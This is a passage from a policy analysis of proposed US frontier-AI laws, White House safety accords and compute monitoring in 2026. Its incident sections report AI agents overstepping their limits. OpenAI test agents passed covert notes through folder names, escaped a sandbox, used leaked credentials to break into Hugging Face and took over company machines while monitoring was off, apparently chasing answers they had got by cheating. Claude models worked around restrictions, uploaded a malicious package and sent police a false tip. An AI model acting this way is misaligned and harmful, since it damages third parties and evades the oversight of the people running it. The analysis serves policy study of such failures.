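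But the FCC also operates under an act of Congress that forbids it to censor broadcasts, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, yet ABC still suspended the show. An AI law would need stronger protections, such as short deadlines, published reasons and a rapid appeal. Letting officials block a model only if it failed a specified test would also help, because a power to stop any model that seems too dangerous leaves more room for favoritism.

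Congress could require the agency to publish each decision and how long the company waited for it, so that outsiders could check whether companies on better terms with the White House were treated more favorably. But there are so few frontier developers that it might take years to tell political bias from chance.

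## Whether company and White House safeguards are enough

Johnson and Sacks think AI developers can restrain themselves, and White House policy is largely based on the same belief. A fair test of that belief came in 2026, when several developers' models broke into other organizations' computers even though the companies' own safeguards were supposed to prevent it.

### What the companies have set up

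The leading developers publish safety frameworks in which they list dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has them. The company usually runs the tests, decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and can rewrite the framework. After one break-in in July, AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. A month later OpenAI wrote only that its next models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether its models had reached that level.

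Two companies have since agreed to give outside evaluators access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

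Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the law requires banks to admit examiners, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. At OpenAI, the agreed scope of an assessment matters just as much, because an assessor who studies only models nearing release could easily miss problems in a research experiment.

These arrangements began after the year's worst incidents, so nobody knows yet whether they would have caught those incidents. One encouraging sign is that Anthropic evidently didn't stop METR from publishing an awkward finding in November, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Casar used the estimate within a day to call for a ban.

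### Federal reviews and the Super Intelligence Force

The government has added its own voluntary arrangements. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers developers a 30-day federal review before they launch a model and is aimed at the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

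Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House invited companies to a briefing. The White House would not comment on whether it would publish the details. A developer that wasn't invited might have had to decide whether to join a review without knowing its terms.

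The September 29 accord was broader. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

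Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), to oversee the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That period ends in mid-February. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks chairs, for a report on AI risk.

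The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

- By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on its compliance.

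*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" of model behavior that the controls are supposed to cover. No date has been set for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not yet looked at a model.

If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors about three months after signing the accord, an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, which could take about 18 months to get that far.

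### Whether a company may refuse

The SI Force has no statutory authority, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can't fine a company, demand records or stop a release. The accord isn't legally enforceable either, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, and Trump called it only "morally binding". A company can therefore decline to sign, miss a deadline or withdraw without breaking any law specific to the accord.

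The Federal Trade Commission might be able to use existing consumer protection law against a company that lied about keeping its promises, since it can act against deceptive business practices. But Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump didn't include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

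A company that refuses the government can lose business. In an earlier dispute over military use of Anthropic's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that might have let him compel the company to hand the technology over. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian", but in April an appeals court declined to lift it, Tom's Hardware reported.

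A company that ignored the SI Force would have to consider whether something similar might happen again. The Commerce Department had also put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June. These powers could make a voluntary safety program more effective, but only if the president wants to use them for safety. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Companies may well conclude that the government is more likely to punish them for defying it than for being careless.

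### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began in a safety test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software from an internal server that was connected to it.

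Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the agents' behavior to those 198 tasks, which the agents kept trying to solve.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other notes in the names of folders on the internal server. They also found flaws in the server that its maker didn't know about, and used them to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. To break in, they used 14 of its users' credentials, which they found in a public dataset, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software.

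The agents gained nothing by this. Most already had the right answer from earlier cheating but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | One team saw signs of both, but the staff who later led the July response did not grasp their significance |
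| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | Traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server, which they already controlled | Took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19–20 | Took over a group of OpenAI's own computers | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |
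| July 21 | | Told the public |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

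OpenAI therefore went public quickly, within two days of the decisive alert, but this was 56 days after agents first reached the internet and 10 days after the break-in began. The speed is also weaker evidence of candor than it seems, because Hugging Face already held evidence pointing to OpenAI and could probably have identified the company without a confession.

Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI was promising a technical report but had given no date for it, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense and to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published a long report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization,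 published an independent report on the models' behavior the same day.

#### The harm

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application that another company's customer was running. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The damage was limited, but the agents had enough access to do far more if that had helped with their tasks.

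A class action in California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law, Duball reported. The case could show whether a developer is liable for a break-in that no employee ordered. The answer matters a good deal to Sacks's argument for relying on lawsuits.

#### The safeguards that were off

OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests, where its models were under the fewest restrictions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably a little generous, because the company improved the system after studying this incident.

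According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack, while executives pressed for faster testing.

A federal review before launch would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company had no plans to release it. Agents running on that model got back onto the internet on July 8, the day Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A copy of GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards later joined the attack.

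### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reporting break-ins by its own models. By September 9 it had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. Testers working for the UK government reported a separate case.

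CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one of its models hacked another company during a test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure led its rivals to search their own records. If it did, the disclosure did some good across the industry, but the other companies might not have searched so soon without it.

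On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

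*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that an Anthropic test model had also submitted visa applications. The applications prompted the SI Force's first action, a warning to AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The task force has no penalty for delay, but its warning drew attention to the right problem. The companies took longer to notice these incidents than to announce them.

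### Promises to slow down

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments, made in 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Critics took this as proof that companies keep their promises only while it is convenient. The Next Web reported that a November 18 statement organized by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision as one reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

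Twelve days later, Amodei (November 2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had nonetheless put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

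The delay has some value, because Anthropic gave up time in a competitive market and no law required it to. However, smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The company's old promise was conditional, so outsiders could point to a failed safeguard and ask why it was still training. Now Anthropic decides case by case when to slow down and for how long. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but the public criticism may have had some influence.

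OpenAI has also held back. After the July incident it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A month later, the day before the accord, it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported. Even so, its Astra models were among the strongest on the market by early December, so the interruptions can't have set it back very far.

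These examples partly answer critics of the skeptics by showing that a company will sometimes slow down alone, at least for weeks and at a time it chooses. But nobody has yet shown that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals kept going.

### What a law would have changed

Once the companies understood what their models had done, they generally stopped the tests, investigated and published a good deal. Their worst failures came earlier, when staff missed a warning or didn't pass it on. A law that only required companies to disclose what they already knew would therefore have prevented little of the harm.

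The usefulness of the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would have depended on when the 72 hours began. If they had begun with the July 19 alert, OpenAI would have easily met the deadline, but the break-in was already over. If they had begun on June 27, when responders found agents using a message board and the internal server to move around the network, a report would have been due on June 30, and the government would have had 11 days to intervene. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI's staff thought the test could safely continue, so they probably wouldn't have reported it unless the rules had named this kind of event.

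The bill's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would also have been too slow, because the attack on Hugging Face came only 46 days after the agents' first access to the internet.

The Senate draft that Stan described would require approval before release, so it would not have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A shutdown power would not have helped much either. The House bill to create one appeared within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Baeza Garcia reported, but the company had already stopped the tests itself. Officials could have used such a power in late June only if someone had told them what was happening.

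The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators inside the company, who would have had a better chance of catching the problem. They might have asked why OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover its riskiest tests, or taken the June alert more seriously. But the draft would also require them to test models before internal use, and hacking tests are what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. A law that requires more testing should therefore also set standards for containing the models under test, such as monitoring that staff can't leave turned off and a check that the sandbox has no route to the internet.

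Even good standards would not eliminate accidents, because software will still have unknown flaws and people will still configure computers wrongly. But Congress could require several independent barriers, so that one mistake alone wouldn't let a model out.

An audit of OpenAI's compliance with its safety plan would have found the gap in monitoring only if OpenAI had promised in the plan to monitor such tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organization could also have criticized the plan for omitting those tests, but OpenAI would not necessarily have had to follow its advice.

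That bill would have done little to help the employees who reportedly warned OpenAI, because its confidential channel is for critical safety incidents and they were worried about one that hadn't happened yet. A channel for reporting dangerous practices, with protection against being fired, would have helped them more.

The false police tip, at the other extreme, was embarrassing and slow to come to light. But it almost certainly falls short of a critical safety incident, so Anthropic could have taken just as long to report it under the bill. Congress could add a lower category for any unauthorized action on an outside system and require the company to tell the system's owner promptly. That would produce many trivial reports, but it would also help officials spot a pattern before a serious incident.

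Anthropic's February decision would also have remained legal under the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer drop a commitment as long as it explains why. To keep companies from dropping a promise to pause, Congress would have to write the condition for pausing into law or forbid them to weaken their plans without an official's consent.

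## Deciding which AI systems the rules cover

A law that sets a condition for pausing AI development has to specify which companies and models it covers. The bills do this by training compute, company size, or what the system can do. Hawley and Blumenthal use compute alone for their testing program. Obernolte and Trahan combine compute with revenue and spending in the FRONTIER Act. Sanders and Casar use compute for their pause and the system's abilities for their permanent ban.

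### Training compute

Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate its compute from the planned number of parameters and tokens. The developer therefore knows whether a compute threshold applies, and no official has to judge how capable the finished model is.

Suppose a company owns chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the company gets only 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

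10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over 96 days on 30,000 chips.

If each chip rents for $2 an hour, an illustrative price, the larger run costs about $139 million. Few companies can spend that much on one model today, but more will be able to as computing gets cheaper, and a fixed compute threshold would cover them too. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, raised this problem in 2024, and legislators added a requirement that the computing power used for training cost at least $100 million. But if prices halve every two years, the run in this example would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the amended bill would no longer cover it.

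Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), SB 1047's supporters mostly defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate which models have passed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that it was not known whether OpenAI's o1 and o3, two of the best-known models of the time, had passed it. A law with a compute threshold would therefore depend on developers reporting their training compute honestly.

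#### Capable models below the threshold

If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, or 12 days on the same 30,000 chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists sources of such progress, including training methods, data and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it use tools and carry out long tasks). None of these requires more chips, so a company could improve its models considerably without approaching the threshold.

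Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves even more. Suppose a model with one trillion parameters writes one trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer uses them to train a model with 100 billion parameters:

- Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold.
- Writing the solutions takes about 2 × 10^24 operations, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

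Even if the law counted both, the smaller model would stay below 3 percent of the threshold, but it might still acquire many of the stronger model's skills.

Developers also use a growing amount of computation after pretraining. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. o1 and later models like it do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, so their abilities depend partly on how much computation a user pays for. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and math, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it.

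By 2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from about 1 percent when compute thresholds first appeared. Whether a model is covered can therefore depend on whether the law counts post-training. A model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if both stages count.

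Legislators would also have to decide whether failed experiments and work repeated after a crash count toward the threshold, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning after release. Lawyers can answer these questions, but each answer gives companies another way to stay just under the threshold. A hundred small models working together, each below the threshold, might also be as dangerous as one large model.

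These faults matter less in a reporting law than in a pause, because a developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold would have to file some paperwork under a reporting law but couldn't build the model at all under a pause. Dangerous models that stay below the threshold are a problem for both kinds of law.

### The size of the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers and paying less attention to the features of each model. In their sample wording, a law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't insist on that figure or on particular duties, which could range from publishing information to the kind of inspections that nuclear plants face. Ball joined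 the White House's science policy office after they wrote the paper.

Some supporters of regulating AI developers as whole institutions compare them with banks rather than drug makers, because developers keep running and changing their models after release. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can assess each one separately. But a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators watch the whole bank.

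Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Neither might be especially dangerous alone, but someone could use them together to cause harm.

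A company-based rule would also avoid much of the argument over what counts as a new model. Under an approval law, that definition largely determines how many testers are needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each developer instead report regularly on major new abilities in any of its systems, with extra reports before especially risky decisions. This would work well for audits and reporting, but less well for approval before release, because an official would still need to know exactly what the company wants to release.

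A developer might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking regulators already address similar evasion by treating companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that this would be easy to notice.

Small companies are a harder problem. If it became cheap to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion spending threshold would exempt many of the companies able to build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models might also help, but the two worry about the effect on personal liberty and doubt the limits would work without close international cooperation.

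The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, but a company needs both high revenue and high spending to reach the upper tiers. A laboratory that had spent $4 billion over three years without selling anything would therefore not have to publish a safety plan. The Carnegie paper's sample rule would cover that laboratory, because it has no revenue test and requires only that spending exceed $1 billion in at least one year.

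Even a rule based on spending has to describe the technology, or it would cover every large software company. The sample wording covers work on models intended to reason about as well as a typical person, or better. A company would have to decide which of its projects fit that description before it could add up what it spent on them.

### What a system can do

Rules based on abilities target the danger directly, so they could cover a small model with a dangerous skill and exclude a large harmless one. They also require Congress to define those abilities.

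The September 3 summary of the Sanders-Casar bill covered AI that could "match or exceed" people at a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. The term usually means AI that can equal human reasoning. If Astra did qualify, the proposed ban might have covered a product already on the market.

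The bill covers only systems that exceed people in most domains or tasks, but whether a system does so depends on which people and tasks the government chooses for comparison. If an agency chose 100 tasks, and a model beat the average adult at 80 of them but a specialist at only 30, the model would meet that threshold only when compared with the average adult.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition also includes AI that only matches people in most domains, but it adds two conditions. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the system must be able to operate on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially to modify itself to get around human control. Doubt about whether a system meets the definition would do little harm in their research program, but under the Sanders-Casar bill someone could go to prison in such a case.

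#### The precursor traits and a current model

The table applies the bill's two definitions of superintelligence and five of its six precursor traits to Claude Mythos 5, the less filtered version of Anthropic's June model. This tests Reason's charge that the ban on precursor traits would criminalize AI already in use.

| What the bill covers | Evidence about Claude Mythos 5 | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
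| Exceeding people in most domains or tasks | The result changes with the people and tasks in the comparison | Disputable |
| Planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Nobody has shown that it can | Probably not |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic's AI systems, probably including this one, did 26 percent of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision | Very likely |
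| Bypassing restrictions to hack into computers | It uploaded a malicious package to a real software repository during a test | Likely |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic blocks high-risk biology work in the public version | Depends on how much help counts |
| Deceiving humans | It can write a convincing false message | Yes, read literally |
| Modifying its own functions | With access, it can edit the software around it, but changing its parameters requires more training | Depends on what "functions" means |

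The evidence on hacking is open to dispute. A configuration error had connected Anthropic's models to the internet, so the company could argue that Claude hadn't bypassed any restriction. OpenAI would have more trouble making that argument, because its agents had exploited software flaws to escape their test environment.

Research automation is the strongest evidence for Reason's charge. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether doubling the pace of improvement counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. A model needs only one trait to be covered, and the sponsors say current models have this one, so a court that read the text literally would probably find that the bill covers today's leading models.

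The bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a judge might decide that a chatbot's ability to write a misleading email doesn't count. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. These arguments might keep ordinary chatbots outside the bill, but they would do little for a model that automates AI research, because automating that research is one of the most direct routes to superintelligence.

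The word "criminalize" is also mostly fair. The ban covers possessing or funding a covered system, so it could reach a university that keeps a copy or an investor who pays for one. Criminal penalties cover reckless violations, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. Under the September summary, companies could also face a "corporate death penalty". The Constitution bars Congress from punishing people for building a model before the law existed, but keeping the model afterward could still be a crime.

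Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do before they have harmed anyone. That objection is weaker, since governments already restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens without waiting for an attack. The sponsors presumably want companies to remove these abilities from existing models, and Casar drew attention to the precursor ban. But he also said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on systems that can deceive people, because nearly any chatbot can help with a lie.

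Congress could narrow the traits by setting a minimum level for each, such as a score on a government test. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only after a company discovers a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by requiring every developer above a compute or spending threshold to run the tests, and using the results only to decide what each developer must do next.

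Tests would still come too late to prevent a dangerous training run. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is trained, and its abilities are hardest to measure during training. A rule based on abilities is therefore easier to apply before a model's release than before its training.

### Recursive self-improvement

Casar and Khanna want to ban recursive self-improvement before it goes further, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. A law that prohibited AI from doing most of the programming would immediately force those companies to change how they work, even though programming is only part of research.

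Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 30 of them for writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes:

30 ÷ 10 + 70 = 73 hours

The company uses AI for nearly all its code but finishes projects only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI did 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster and left the other 10 hours of decisions to people, the project would take 19 hours, and research would move more than five times as fast. A ban that applied only when no humans were involved would allow this speedup.

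Full automation would nonetheless be an important change, according to Forethought. Soon after AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, companies could run far more of these systems than there are leading human researchers today, which would make progress much faster. That makes full automation a natural threshold for the rules, but a government that waited for clear evidence of it might have little time left to respond.

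Congress could instead cap how much AI speeds up a company's research, but someone would then have to establish how fast the research would have gone without AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so even a careful outside evaluator can't yet tell whether the company would exceed a limit of twice that pace.

A compute threshold would not settle which AI systems the rules should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which a company uses a large model to discover a much more efficient network design, then trains a successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators could extend the law to any model that came from a covered one, but they would have to decide how much of the discovery to credit to the AI and how much to the human researchers. If the successor helped design another model, the same question would come up again.

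A more practical definition might focus on particular decisions. For example, Congress could prohibit an AI system from starting a large training run, choosing its successor's goals or approving that successor for internal use unless a named employee agreed. Inspectors could check the company's records for those approvals. They would find it much harder to tell whether the employee understood the decision, especially if another AI system had written the summary the employee relied on.

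## Monitoring computing power and enforcing the rules

Nearly every rule in the bills depends on inspectors knowing that a large training run took place, because a company that hides a run also avoids any audit, test or pause it would have triggered. Hiding a run completely is difficult, though, since a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many employees, all of which leave traces.

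| Source of information | What it reveals | What it misses | In use by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Training plans, compute, test results | Whatever the developer hides or misjudges | Some state safety reports, but no federal notice of training runs |
| Cloud companies' records | Who rents chips, and how many | Developers that own their chips | Partly, for customers linked to China |
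| Chip sales | The first buyer | Resale and smuggling | Partly, through export licenses |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is computing | Announced by Nvidia for some foreign customers |
| Electricity use | That a site is large and busy | Whether it is training a model or serving users | Utilities have the data, but no AI regulator collects it |
| Data center inspections | The number of chips, and possibly their logs | Work at other sites or between visits | Only for export controls |
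| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and ignored warnings | Anything no insider will report | Partly, under state law |

Most existing federal monitoring covers chips and customers abroad. Officials set it up to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so they learn little from it about what American companies are training in the United States.

### The 2023 reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the model's results in red-team tests.

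Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted if its chips shared one data center and a fast network and could together perform 10^20 operations a second in theory. If each chip can perform 10^15, that means:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Such a cluster can finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so officials could compare companies' reports of clusters with their reports of training runs. If a company declared a cluster of this size but no training run for six months, officials could ask how it had used the chips. The company might have been using them to serve chatbot users, which would be an innocent explanation.

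The order gave officials no power to stop a training run. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and revoked the order that day. The department had relied on the Defense Production Act, and critics doubted that Congress had meant a law about industrial mobilization to cover supervising software. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

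The reports that companies must now file are required mostly by state laws on safety plans and incidents, and they differ from advance notice of a training run. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". A federal reporting law would make false reports punishable, and officials could then use other records to expose them, but it wouldn't make companies honest by itself.

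### Cloud companies' customer records

A developer that rents chips from a cloud company has to tell the company who it is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The Biden administration didn't finish the rule.

The Trump administration has since added customer checks to its export controls. A January 2026 rule allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A broader rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that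 provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wants to stop companies from renting in a third country the chips they can't legally import.

"Significant" here means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. It also counts linked data centers together, so a customer can't stay below the threshold just by spreading its work across several sites.

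Congress could apply the same method to American customers, but it would work less well for the biggest developers. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centers, so it would be both the cloud company and the customer. The method would be better at finding small, unregistered laboratories that rent computing power.

### Chip sales and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its sales records would give a regulator a good list of first buyers, but the list would go out of date when buyers resold their chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he hadn't known chips were going to China through a customer called Megaspeed,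 according to Hashim and colleagues. If the manufacturer doesn't know where its chips end up, the government won't be able to find out from a register of sales.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted to places where they aren't allowed. The department could choose among inspections, written assurances from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, Legis1 reports.

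#### How a location check works

A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away, so it can't be in Beijing. A slow response proves much less, because the network may have been busy. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that satellite navigation can't substitute for this method, because its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

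The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not an approved data center from a warehouse across town. A prohibited customer may also be using a chip over the internet even if it has never left its approved building, so the government also needs the remote-access rule.

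#### The dispute over feasibility

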